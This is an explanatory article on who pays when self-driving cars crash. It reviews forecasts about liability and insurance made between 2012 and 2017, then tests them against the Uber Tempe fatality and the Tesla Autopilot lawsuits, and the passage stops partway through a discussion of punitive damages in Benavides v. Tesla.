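# How Early Forecasts About Self-Driving Car Liability Held Up

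## How does the law decide who pays for a car crash?

A self-driving car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself for some or all of a trip. When one injures somebody, the rules on who pays come mostly from tort law, which lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury for money. In the United States, tort law is mainly state law, and most of its rules about cars come from judges' decisions in cases where a person was driving.

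Self-driving cars went from desert trials to city streets in under twenty years. In March 2004 fifteen robot vehicles set off on a 140-mile race across the Mojave organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Products Liability and Driverless Cars* (2014), by the UCLA engineering professor John Villasenor, reports that none of them reached the ten-mile mark. Five vehicles finished a similar course eighteen months later, and Google started its own self-driving project in 2009. From about 2012 to 2017 lawyers, think tanks, consultants and carmakers published forecasts about who would pay when these cars crashed, how car insurance would change, and which laws would follow. Courts, insurers and legislatures have since produced a record to check those forecasts against. How well the forecasts held up matters outside the car industry too, because some people now expect tort law to give the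 developers of other AI systems adequate reasons to be careful.

### An ordinary crash claim

Suppose a driver glances at a phone, runs a red light and breaks another driver's leg. The injured driver can sue for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. She has to show that the other driver owed her a duty of care (on a public road hardly anyone disputes this), that he failed to meet it, and that this failure caused her injury. She can then claim compensation for her medical bills, lost wages, car repairs and pain.

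The money normally comes from the at-fault driver's insurer. Almost every state requires drivers to carry liability cover, which pays the people a driver injures and the driver's legal defence costs. Households buy it as part of personal auto insurance, usually along with cover for damage to their own car, while companies that run fleets buy commercial insurance. The amount an insurer pays out in claims, before its own expenses and profit, is called loss costs. A household's premium depends heavily on who drives and on that person's record. In about a dozen "no-fault" states, each driver's own insurer pays for minor injuries regardless of who caused the crash, and people can sue only over serious injuries.

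Few of these claims reach a courtroom. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, estimated that police reported about 5.6 million crashes in 2012. Only a small percentage of them led to lawsuits. After more than a century of car cases, lawyers and insurance adjusters can usually guess what a jury would do, and they settle on that basis. Some law firms handle the smaller claims in bulk.

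Often both drivers share the blame. Under comparative fault, a jury assigns each party a percentage of the responsibility. If a speeding driver loses $100,000 in a crash and the jury finds her 20% responsible, she recovers $80,000. Most states would award her nothing if her share reached one half or, in some states, exceeded it. Juries can divide damages between a driver and a carmaker the same way, as one did in 2025 in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

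Lawsuits over crashes rarely target the carmaker, and crash statistics largely explain why. *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System* (Marchant and Lindor, 2012) cites a survey of 5,471 crashes that Congress ordered NHTSA to carry out. Driver factors were the main cause in 5,096 of them, or 93%, while vehicle problems accounted for 130 and road or weather conditions for 135. Investigators recorded the last thing to go wrong before each crash, which is a looser standard than legal fault, so the 93% overstates how often a court would blame only the driver. Even so, after a conventional crash there is nearly always a driver to blame, and the driver nearly always has an insurer.

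When a car drives itself, there is no human driver to blame for the crashes in that survey's biggest category. If driverless cars had prevented nine in ten of the 5,096 driver-caused crashes and changed nothing else, the total would have fallen from 5,471 to about 885. That is a steeper cut than the one in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study* (2026). Software would have been driving in about 510 of the remaining crashes. Together with the 130 vehicle failures, that would make the manufacturer the obvious defendant in about 640 crashes, up from 130. Its legal exposure would rise about fivefold even though the roads were much safer. Much of the forecasting about self-driving cars and the law tried to work out the consequences of that shift.

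### Claims against the manufacturer

Products liability holds a maker or seller responsible for harm that a defective product causes. Claimants usually argue it in more than one way at once. They can allege negligence, as in Villasenor's hypothetical example of a company that tests a fully automatic braking system only on dry roads and then sells it to people who drive in the rain. They can also allege strict liability, which requires proof of a defect but not of carelessness. Strict liability took hold after a California Supreme Court ruling in 1963, and it protects people who bought nothing from the company, such as a passenger in a friend's car.

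"Strict" liability is a misleading term, because courts have brought back a good deal of reasonableness, to an extent that depends on the kind of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the car's own design. In Villasenor's example, a company accidentally ships one car with prototype braking software, and the car crashes because of a flaw that the finished version does not have. The company is strictly liable for such a defect, even if it took all possible care in the factory. A warning defect is a lack of instructions or warnings that would have reduced a foreseeable risk, such as a manual that doesn't mention that the lane-keeping system loses the road markings in snow.

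A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, so every car built to that design has it. Marchant and Lindor regard this as the category that matters most for self-driving cars, since factories can copy software with very few errors and a maker can list the failures it knows about. Most states judge designs mainly by the risk-utility test, under which the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and that the car was not reasonably safe without it. Villasenor's example is a car that hands control back to its driver too late. The injured person argues that the car should have sounded the alarm earlier, and the maker answers that this would have needed very costly new sensors and gained the driver almost no time. Some courts instead, or also, consider what safety an ordinary consumer would expect, but Marchant and Lindor say that test is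 losing favour, particularly where the evidence is technical.

The risk-utility test compares a car with a somewhat better version of the same car. A manufacturer can therefore lose a case even if its car is safer than the average human driver. General Motors had a similar problem in the 1990s, when people sued over pickup trucks whose fuel tanks sat outside the frame, where a side impact could set them alight. The company argued that the trucks were more crashworthy overall than most vehicles on the road. This did little to persuade juries, one of which awarded $101 million in punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant. A Georgia appeals court later reversed that verdict, and according to Marchant and Lindor, almost every state now limits punitive awards in some way.

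Many states require drivers to carry only about $25,000 of liability insurance per injured person, which a few days in intensive care can use up. A carmaker can pay far more, so when injuries are severe, a lawyer has good reason to look for a defect in the car even if the driver was plainly at fault. The lawyer has much less reason to do so for a broken leg, because proving a defect requires expert witnesses, whose fees can exceed the value of the claim.

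### Driver assistance and driverless cars

"Self-driving" can refer to driver assistance or to driverless cars, which have very different legal consequences. Driver assistance systems, such as Tesla Autopilot, steer and brake, but a human must supervise them. A driverless car does all the driving within set conditions, with no human supervising from the seat. A robotaxi is a driverless car that carries paying passengers in a company's fleet.

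The engineering body SAE International divides the range more finely, into six levels that regulators and companies now use as the standard.

| SAE level | What the car does | What the human does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or steps in for a moment | Drives | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises all the time | Tesla Autopilot |
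| 3 | Drives in set conditions | Takes over on request | Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot |
| 4 | Drives in set conditions and can stop safely by itself | Nothing, within those conditions | Waymo robotaxi |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing | None in service |

SAE levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, and levels 4 and 5 are driverless. Level 3 falls between them because the human may look away but has to be ready to take over again. Villasenor, writing in 2014, used NHTSA's own 2013 scale, which ran only from 0 to 4. Level 4 on that scale meant full self-driving, and automatic emergency braking counted as level 1. NHTSA switched to SAE's levels in 2016.

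The automation levels are engineering categories that no court has to follow, but they do reflect whether a human was supposed to be watching, which a jury will have to decide. The same question came up earlier in aviation. In a 1949 case over a midair collision, a federal court in Ohio blamed the pilot of a plane flying on autopilot because whoever is in charge of the aircraft still has to keep a lookout. A driver at level 2 is in much the same position, but a passenger in the back of a robotaxi has no duty to keep watch.

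### Liability as an incentive

Tort law compensates victims, and it is also meant to make people careful before there are any. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. How strong a reason depends on the company's expected liability:

expected liability = chance of harm × chance that the harm leads to payment × damages

Suppose a carmaker has 10,000 cars on the road with a software flaw, and each car has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a crash that costs its victims $1 million. The expected harm is $1,000 a car, or $10 million across the fleet. Removing the flaw would cost $400 a car, or $4 million in all, so the fix is worth making. But if the company pays damages for only 30% of the harm, its expected liability is $300 a car, or $3 million. The company saves $1 million by skipping the fix, and society as a whole ends up $6 million worse off.

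One standard test for negligence weighs the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent, and a court that applied it here would find against the company. The company still saves money by skipping the fix, because seven in ten victims collect nothing. The $4 million fix would be worth buying for the company only if more than 40% of the $10 million in harm led to payment. At 30%, the company will take every precaution that costs less than 30 cents per dollar of harm prevented and skip those that cost between 30 cents and a dollar. The incentive is adequate when expected liability is close enough to expected harm that the company gains by taking every precaution worth its cost to society.

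Crash victims may not be fully compensated for the harm they suffer. A victim may never learn that software contributed to the crash, or only the company may have the data needed to prove it. Claims may settle for less than the loss, state law may cap damages, and a small company may go bankrupt before it pays. A company with liability insurance pays premiums instead of damages, so liability gives it a reason to be careful only to the extent that its premiums reflect its own risk.

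Expected liability can also be too high. If the three victims in ten who get paid received $3.3 million each instead of $1 million, expected liability would rise back to about $10 million, which is the usual economic argument for punitive damages. If they received $5 million each, it would reach $15 million. The company might then keep a car off the road even though it would have prevented more harm than it caused, which is the outcome Marchant and Lindor feared. The formula also leaves out a company's other losses from a crash, such as recalls, lost customers or a suspended permit. These may matter more than any lawsuit to a firm that needs a state's permission to operate.

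### How many driverless cars there are

Nearly all the driverless rides in the United States come from Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. It had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and wanted 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026). It operates in 15 cities in eight states and provides more than half a million paid rides a week (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, 2026). Bloomberg estimates that more than 1,200 of the cars are in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, with smaller fleets in cities such as Austin, Atlanta and Miami (relayed in Herger, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, 2026). State regulator data show 1,528,823 rides in California in September, about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). The cars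 mostly keep to city streets. Only five of Waymo's 13 operating areas had freeway service before the company suspended it nationwide in November (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*, 2026). Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 and now runs driverless cars in Texas and Florida. By October 2026 its cars had covered a little over 3.3 million miles without a supervisor, about a tenth of what Waymo drove in California in the third quarter alone. Americans own about 290 million cars and light trucks, so Waymo's fleet is roughly one vehicle in 70,000. At 20,000 cars it would be about one in 14,500.

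## What did experts predict between 2012 and 2017?

Eight predictions, labelled A to H, cover most of what experts disputed about self-driving cars and the law in those years. Many forecasters wrote "may" and "if" rather than "will", so a fair score has to account for their conditions.

### Who would pay

Claim A is that liability will move from drivers to manufacturers. Marchant and Lindor, both then at Arizona State University's law school, argued in 2012 that the cars would "shift the responsibility for avoiding accidents from the driver to the vehicle manufacturer". They reasoned that if a car with no driver crashes, most likely its collision-avoidance system failed or it met conditions its programmers had not prepared it for. The injured person could sue the carmaker, a parts supplier, a programmer or, if the road helped to guide the car, the road's designer. Marchant and Lindor expected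 the carmaker to pay in most cases because it has the most money and is responsible for the finished product, whereas a supplier is liable only for a part that was defective when it left the supplier.

Marchant and Lindor also expected more people to sue carmakers. After an ordinary collision, an injured person who sues a carmaker usually sues the maker of their own car for failing to protect them. If a self-driving car's mistake contributed to the crash, people in every vehicle involved would have reason to sue that car's maker. But they thought that if a car drove itself only some of the time, its owner could bear some or all of the blame for using the system in weather that the manual ruled out, or for carelessly failing to take over.

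RAND, a non-profit research organisation, was more tentative in *Autonomous Vehicle Technology*, its guide for policymakers published in 2014 and revised in 2016. James Anderson, Nidhi Kalra and four colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed about 30 people from carmakers, technology firms and government agencies. They wrote that manufacturers' liability "may increase", and that drivers' share of the blame would fall roughly in line with how much of the driving the car seemed to do. A lane-departure warning would leave the driver responsible, but it would be odd to blame a driver who had used an autopilot properly. They also expected manufacturers to resist the change by trying to preserve the idea that crashes are the driver's fault, even once cars could safely drive without supervision. Claim A was therefore a firm forecast for driverless cars but a much weaker one for driver assistance.

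Claim E, that manufacturers will accept liability themselves, rests on statements from a single week in October 2015. According to Volvo Cars' *US urged to establish nationwide Federal guidelines for autonomous driving*, chief executive Håkan Samuelsson was to tell a seminar in Washington that Volvo would accept "full liability" whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Korosec (2015), in *Volvo CEO*, summarized Volvo's answer to who is responsible as "us". A few days earlier, Google and Mercedes-Benz had made similar but conditional statements, off camera, to CBS News' *Hands Off the Wheel* (2015). According to the broadcast, as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Who's at fault when a self driving car crashes*, the companies would pay "if their technology is at fault once it becomes commercially available".

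Volvo's pledge also had limits, its senior engineer Erik Coelingh told Harris in *Why You Shouldn’t Worry About Liability for Self-Driving Car Accidents*. The company would not pay if a customer misused the system or another road user caused the crash. Volvo planned to provide its first self-driving cars, a hundred XC90s, to customers in Gothenburg by 2017. They would not drive themselves in snow, and Volvo would be able to switch off the technology remotely.

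With these conditions, the pledge is close to a promise to pay what a court would order anyway. Villasenor told Harris that the manufacturer had always been "squarely in the liability chain", and that the pledge would not settle disputes over whether the car or its driver was at fault. The pledge would still be worth a lot to crash victims if the company paid them without requiring proof of a defect. Claim E therefore depends on how manufacturers handled crash claims.

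RAND's forecast that carmakers would keep blaming drivers is consistent with the pledge. A company can accept liability for a car designed to drive itself while its owner watches television, and still argue that the owner of a car with driver assistance should have been watching the road.

### Whether the law would cope

Claim B is that existing tort law will cope without broad new statutes. Villasenor defended it in a 2014 paper for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. He began by arguing that courts had dealt with many unfamiliar products since the 1960s. Their rulings had shaped state statutes and the Restatements, the American Law Institute's influential summaries of the law, which guided later rulings. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, had saved about 2,200 lives from 2008 to 2010 without raising questions that courts could not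 answer.

He then found that the usual grounds for suing suited the new cars. If a company advertised that drivers would "very rarely" need to take over, and the car asked them to every three minutes, a buyer could sue for misrepresentation even if the car worked as designed. He also doubted that legislators could write better rules in advance. If Congress overrode state law with a single liability standard, any mistakes it made would apply in every state.

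Villasenor saw "no reason to expect that the legal system will be unable" to resolve the new questions, and he wrote that sales need not wait for the answers. Still, he supported some legislation. An Illinois court had ruled in 1996 that a manufacturer could be liable for a modification made after sale if it was reasonably foreseeable. Kits that make ordinary cars self-driving would one day be foreseeable, so he wanted state laws to protect the original carmaker from claims over the kits. He also wanted federal regulators to deal with commercial vehicles and, in the long term, to set safety standards for self-driving cars.

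The historical record is good evidence of whether courts can find an answer, but weaker evidence of how long they take or how much a claimant has to spend to get one. RAND described a catch-22 in which companies may hold back because the law is uncertain, but courts can settle the law only after the cars are sold and someone sues. "Coping" is also an easy standard to meet if few cases reach judgment. A useful test of claim B is whether judges decided the cases that reached them under ordinary negligence and products liability rules, and whether legislatures left those rules alone.

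### Safer cars or delayed cars

Claim C, also Villasenor's, is that half a century of products liability precedents would give manufacturers "a very strong set of incentives to make their products as safe as possible". The reasoning has four steps.

1. A manufacturer has to pay for injuries that defects in its cars cause.
2. Its duties continue after the sale. More than thirty states had adopted some version of these duties by 2007, so a company that discovers a dangerous software fault cannot simply keep quiet.
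3. Manufacturers know this, and they spend money on safety before they sell anything.
4. The spending works, and "in the overwhelming majority of cases" the cars are safe.

Villasenor's argument shows that manufacturers have some incentive to be careful. That incentive would be very strong only if most of the harm led to payment, and Villasenor did not estimate how much would. History gives some reason to doubt that the incentive is very strong. RAND pointed out that carmakers had often been reluctant to install seat belts, air bags and antilock brakes, although these could save many lives and injured people could sue carmakers the whole time. Carmakers were reluctant to install air bags partly because they feared taking over the driver's legal responsibility for crashes.

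Claim D is that this fear of liability will delay or stop the technology. In *Liability and Regulation of Autonomous Vehicle Technologies*, an earlier RAND study, Kalra, Anderson and Wachs (2009) expected liability to rise for manufacturers and fall for drivers, so manufacturers might delay cars that would benefit society. Marchant and Lindor gave the fullest version of the argument.

1. Self-driving cars crash less often, but the manufacturer becomes the defendant in most of the crashes that remain.
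2. A good overall safety record is a poor defence in court, as General Motors found with its pickup trucks. A jury also awarded $18.5 million against the company over passenger air bags that failed to deploy, even though no rule then required the company to fit them. In cases about all-terrain vehicles, courts have generally stopped manufacturers from comparing the risk with that of snowmobiles or motorcycles.
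3. After a crash, an expert can nearly always describe a small design change that would have prevented it. The change looks cheap beside a death or serious injury, so the manufacturer "will almost always lose" the argument about costs and benefits.
4. Jurors may be especially angry when a safety device hurts somebody, a reaction that psychologists call betrayal aversion.
5. Manufacturers cannot recover the full cost by raising prices, because buyers undervalue protection from future risks.

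Marchant and Lindor concluded that liability "may be a barrier that blocks the introduction" of self-driving cars if juries gave little weight to the cars' overall safety and the cars failed at a significant rate. They thought a significant failure rate was likely, at least in the early years.

The third step is the strongest, because software can always be improved a little and hindsight shows where. The fifth is the weakest. RAND replied that people who pay less for car insurance can afford to pay more for the car, and that manufacturers can insure themselves against lawsuits. It saw no clear case yet for shielding manufacturers from liability. The precedents are also not discouraging enough to support the argument. Lawsuits, or the fear of them, worried some industries enough that Congress limited liability for nuclear power in 1957, childhood vaccines in 1986 and small aircraft in 1994.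 Air bags and antilock brakes both led to lawsuits and still became standard equipment, but they left a human driving, so they are weak evidence about cars that drive themselves.

Claims C and D cannot both hold in their strong forms, because if liability leads manufacturers to build and sell very safe cars, it has not blocked those cars. The weaker forms are compatible, since liability could make the cars safer and also delay them. In *Automated Driving and Product Liability* (2017), Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, showed how this could happen. Many drivers are underinsured, so part of the harm that ordinary cars do goes uncompensated. The manufacturer of a self-driving car would have to pay for more of the harm its cars do, and would add that cost to their price. A self-driving car could then look more expensive than an ordinary one even if it did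 less harm, and fewer people would buy it.

Claims C and D are also true only if liability is large. If most harm never led to payment, manufacturers would have too little reason to fix their cars and even less to keep them off the market.

### Insurance, federal rules and dates

Claim F is that personal auto insurance will shrink sharply. The consulting firm KPMG forecast in 2015 that the business could shrink by about 60% within 25 years. Safer cars would mean fewer claims, and manufacturers and fleet owners would take over some of the cover that households used to buy. There was already some evidence that safer cars reduce claims. Villasenor cites a 2012 study by the Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurance industry research body, which found that insurers of a Volvo model with low-speed automatic braking received 15% fewer claims for damage to other people's property and 33% fewer for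 injuries to other people.

RAND thought separate car insurance might eventually become unnecessary, because health and home insurance could cover crash injuries, as they already do when a cyclist falls. It considered this unlikely in the near term, since states would have to rewrite their laws. RAND also said premiums might fall more slowly than crashes. Insurers find it easy to price small, frequent accidents, but the remaining crashes might be rare and severe, and a single programming error could affect many cars at once.

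Claim G is that federal rules will arrive soon, including compulsory car-to-car radio. The radio prediction came from the regulator, NHTSA, which announced in February 2014 that it would start work on a proposal to require new vehicles to carry radios that share information with nearby cars "in a future year". The plan needed a mandate because such a radio is useful only if other cars have one. When NHTSA estimated the safety benefits, it assumed that every vehicle would have the device. RAND was less sure the idea would succeed. The government had reserved a band of radio spectrum for it, but since licences became available in 2004, only experiments and demonstrations had used them. Many of the people RAND interviewed thought that a car's own sensors would be enough.

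Experts did not expect quick rules for the driving software itself. NHTSA said in 2013 that regulating the technical performance of automated vehicles was premature, and RAND agreed. A government official told RAND that standards for such a fast-moving technology were like an elephant sitting on a mouse that was trying to run a race. Villasenor expected federal safety standards to take a long time. Volvo wanted federal rules sooner, though it did not predict that Washington would provide them. It said a company could not run credible tests for cars that had to satisfy the different guidelines of 50 states.

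Claim H is that fully self-driving cars will be sold around 2020 and be common by 2025. In 2014 RAND reported that Nissan planned to sell a self-driving car by 2020, and that others expected truly autonomous cars to reach the market "within five to 20 years", or between 2019 and 2034. The market research firm IHS Automotive projected nearly 54 million self-driving cars worldwide by 2035, less than 5% of the roughly 1.2 billion motor vehicles in use when it made the forecast. IHS expected nearly all vehicles to be self-driving only some time after 2050.

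RAND also noted that new safety features have historically taken about 30 years to reach 95% of registered cars. At that pace, a technology that first went on sale in 2020 would be almost universal around 2050. Expecting self-driving cars to be common by 2025 was far more optimistic than any of these forecasts, so if that half of claim H fails, popular optimism is more to blame than these forecasters.

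The date in claim H matters for several other claims. Self-driving cars cannot shrink personal auto insurance much while few people own them, and the promises by Google and Mercedes applied only once their technology was on sale.

### What the more cautious lawyers saw

Smith thought the argument over whether liability would rise or fall confused manufacturers' share of crash costs with the total. He predicted that manufacturers would bear "a bigger slice of a smaller pie of total crash costs". He concluded that existing law was "probably compatible" with automated driving and that the industry's liability costs would be large but not extraordinary. He described his figures as order-of-magnitude estimates and called one of his assumptions, that every vehicle would drive itself on every trip, "pure fantasy".

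He also distinguished the size of a company's liability from the company's uncertainty about it, citing earlier work by the legal scholar Mark Geistfeld on the difference between risk and uncertainty. A company that can predict its legal costs can include them in its prices, while one that cannot may wait or overcharge as a precaution. If that is right, the delay in claim D should shrink as courts decide cases, even if damages stay high.

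Smith's most useful idea was that companies might sell rides instead of cars. A car seller has to estimate a car's lifetime lawsuit costs at the time of sale, while a taxi company collects money on every trip and can raise its fares if lawsuits cost more than expected. RAND had already credited the idea to him in 2014. Volvo's pledge, by contrast, assumed that customers would own their cars.

Kyle Graham wrote about driver assistance, or at least its legal precursors, in the same 2012 issue of the *Santa Clara Law Review* as Marchant and Lindor. RAND cites his observation that people tend to "blame the user" of a new technology, even when it seems clearly defective. Marchant and Lindor, by contrast, worried that jurors would distrust exotic machines and punish the companies that make them. If Graham was right, juries would at first blame the owner, and liability would move to manufacturers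 more slowly than claim A implies.

RAND expected lawsuits over how a car should keep its driver's attention, because people are bad at supervising a machine that rarely needs their help.

### Whose predictions these are

These eight claims come mostly from well-known publications by people who wrote for lawyers, policymakers or the press, and each is specific enough to check at least in part. They leave out many people with a stake in the answer. Dolan (2015) discussed the supposed liability roadblock from the plaintiffs' side in *Shaping liability in the driverless car era*, published in a magazine for plaintiffs' lawyers. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog wrote in 2017 that a fully autonomous transport system was "decades away at best", a much more cautious forecast than claim H. In July 2017, insurers, regulators, consumer representatives and lawyers for both sides were still discussing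 "key uncertainties" at the workshop that led to RAND's *Rethinking Insurance and Liability in the Transformative Age of Autonomous Vehicles*. Almost all the legal forecasts are about American law.

The forecasters also relied on one another. Anderson and Kalra worked on both RAND studies, Marchant and Lindor cite the earlier one, and Villasenor quotes both RAND studies as well as Marchant and Lindor. Their agreement that liability would shift towards manufacturers is therefore weaker evidence than if they had worked separately. Choosing forecasts after the event also risks overrepresenting bold predictions, because the memorable ones are often the boldest.

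| Claim | Who made it | Stated confidence | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: liability will move from drivers to manufacturers | Marchant and Lindor, 2012; RAND, 2014 | "Likely" in 2012, "may" in 2014 | Strongest when the car does all the driving |
| B: existing tort law will cope without broad new statutes | Villasenor, 2014 | High | A few narrow statutes; federal safety standards in the long term |
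| C: products liability will give makers very strong safety incentives | Villasenor, 2014 | High | None stated, but it needs most harm to lead to payment |
| D: fear of liability will delay or stop the technology | Kalra and colleagues, 2009; Marchant and Lindor, 2012 | "May" | Juries give little weight to overall safety; the cars fail fairly often |
| E: makers will accept liability themselves | Volvo Cars, Google and Mercedes-Benz, 2015 | A firm promise | The car is driving itself; its technology is at fault |
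| F: personal auto insurance will shrink sharply | KPMG, 2015; a weaker version from RAND, 2014 | "Could" | Crashes fall a long way and many people use the cars |
| G: federal rules will arrive soon, including compulsory car-to-car radio | NHTSA, 2014, for the radios | A plan with no date | NHTSA completes the rule |
| H: fully self-driving cars will be sold around 2020 and be common by 2025 | Nissan, for sales by 2020 | A company target; no named forecaster for 2025 | The technology is ready and affordable |

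## Who was held responsible when a human was supervising the car?

The forecasters were most confident that drivers would no longer be liable once cars drove themselves. For years afterward, though, nearly all the automated cars on public roads either had only driver assistance or were test cars with an employee at the wheel. Prosecutors and juries therefore first dealt with claim A, that liability will move from drivers to manufacturers, in crashes where a human was supposed to be watching the road.

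### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to take over if the software failed, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major accidents for the federal government, found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to expect people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking when Uber's software was driving. The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety procedures as a contributing factor.

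Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks, for an undisclosed sum, so no court ruled on whether the software was defective. In March 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor said she had found no basis for charging the company with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation.

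Uber's quick payment is weak evidence for claim A, because ordinary employment law explains it just as well. An employer generally has to pay for harm that its employees carelessly cause at work. Uber would probably have owed the family money whether a jury blamed the software or Vasquez, so it had little to gain from a trial about which was at fault. By contrast, a carmaker whose customer crashes can avoid paying if the jury blames only the customer.

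The criminal case fits Kyle Graham's observation that people tend to blame the user of a new technology. So does a prosecution in Los Angeles County, where a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in 2019 and killed two people. The driver pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and also received probation.

### Tesla's early wins and settlements

Tesla began offering Autopilot in October 2015. The company says its features are for "fully attentive" drivers holding the steering wheel (Claims Journal, 2025). Two California juries sided with Tesla in 2023.

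In April a Los Angeles jury awarded nothing to Justine Hsu, who said that Autopilot had steered her Model S into a kerb and that the air bag had injured her face. In October a Riverside County jury heard a case in which a Model 3 had left a highway at about 65 miles per hour and hit a tree, killing its driver, Micah Lee, and badly injuring two passengers. The plaintiffs sought $400 million. Tesla argued that Lee had been drinking and that it was unclear whether Autopilot was on. The jury found no manufacturing defect in the car.

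Everyone hurt in those two crashes was inside the Tesla. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that *Benavides v. Tesla*, which went to trial in 2025, was the first case in which the victim was a third party. Tesla could not blame bystanders, who never chose the technology or had a chance to read its warnings. The same post says an earlier jury had "no trouble" clearing Tesla because the driver had been drinking. If that refers to the Riverside trial, it is an overstatement, since three of the twelve jurors there voted against Tesla.

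Tesla settled other cases just before trial. Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died in March 2018 when his Model X hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot on. Tesla settled with his family in April 2024, as jury selection was about to begin, and kept the amount secret. Most similar suits were dismissed or settled without a trial, according to Fortune (2025).

The two defence verdicts are therefore poor evidence of how strong the typical claim was, because a company that can settle the cases it expects to lose will mostly take to trial the ones it expects to win. Secret settlements also leave no ruling for later claimants to rely on, and outsiders cannot tell whether Tesla paid the full loss or a small part of it.

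### The Key Largo crash

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S with Autopilot engaged on Card Sound Road, a dark, rural road in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone during a call to an airline and reached down for it, and the car went past flashing lights and a stop sign and through a T-intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked on the far side, where Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, had stopped to look at the stars. The impact killed Benavides and left Angulo with broken bones and a brain injury.

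McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. He admitted he had been distracted and settled with the victims separately. The case against Tesla was therefore about whether the company shared the blame for a crash its customer admitted causing.

The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot had three design defects. Tesla let drivers switch it on anywhere, including on roads it was not designed for, when software could have used the car's location to prevent that (called geofencing). Tesla checked whether drivers were paying attention by sensing pressure on the steering wheel instead of watching them with a camera. The emergency braking reacted only to objects in the car's own lane. They also argued that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately.

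Their lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, tied these points to marketing, telling the jury that other carmakers used names such as "driver assist" or "copilot", while "Autopilot" encouraged people to rely on the system too much. McGee testified, "I trusted the technology too much." He had believed the car would warn him and brake if it detected something ahead, according to Michigan Public's *A jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* (2025).

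In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom of the federal court in Miami threw out the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation but let the design, warning and punitive damages claims go to a jury. Her ruling also addressed the use of Autopilot on roads where it was not designed to work, a problem safety investigators had known about since 2016, when Joshua Brown died in an Autopilot crash in Florida.

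Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash. Its trial lawyer, Joel Smith, noted that McGee had driven through the same intersection 30 or 40 times without crashing, and that the difference this time was the dropped phone. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) added that the plaintiffs' experts had not identified any 2019 car with all the features they wanted, and that no car on sale that year could have stopped at McGee's speed with his foot on the accelerator. Under Florida law, juries must judge a design by the state of the art when the company made the product. Tesla also argued that it had followed industry standards and given extensive warnings, which McGee did not read.

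Tesla's argument about the state of the art is stronger for braking than for the other two features, driver monitoring and geofencing. General Motors had sold both since 2017 in Super Cruise, which watched the driver with a camera and worked only on mapped highways. Tesla's statement that no car had *all* the features can still be true. It is harder to know whether either feature would have prevented this crash. Geofencing would have turned Autopilot off on Card Sound Road, but a man looking for a phone with his foot on the accelerator might have crashed without Autopilot. The plaintiffs argued that he would have watched the road more carefully if he had not trusted the car.

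### The verdict

On August 1, 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, $20 million more than their lawyers had asked for. Tesla's share came to $42.57 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million.

Before the trial, Tesla refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million. Considering only this case, the refusal made financial sense if Tesla thought the chance of a $243 million verdict was below about one in four. That threshold would be lower after allowing for smaller awards and legal fees. A company facing many similar suits may also refuse to settle to discourage other claimants. Either way, Tesla's lawyers, who knew Autopilot cases especially well, apparently did not expect this result. Smith and Geistfeld's distinction between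 a large liability and an unpredictable one applies well here.

The split of fault also shows how much of a loss can go unpaid. McGee's 67% amounted to $86.4 million. The terms of his settlement are not public, but few drivers have that much insurance or savings, and Tesla does not have to cover his share. A design change that prevented the crash would have avoided $129 million in harm but saved Tesla only about $43 million in compensation. Compensation alone would give the company too little reason to make the change, as in the earlier example of a carmaker that pays for 30% of the harm. Punitive damages can make up the difference, so the appeal over them matters for claim C, that products liability will give makers very strong safety incentives.

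### Are punitive damages allowed at all?

In Florida, plaintiffs need clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence to win punitive damages. The judge instructed jurors that gross negligence means conduct so reckless that it amounts to conscious disregard for people's lives or safety, according to Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm. Jurors could consider Tesla's finances but could not award a sum that would destroy the company. The plaintiffs' lawyer told them Tesla was worth roughly $77 billion.

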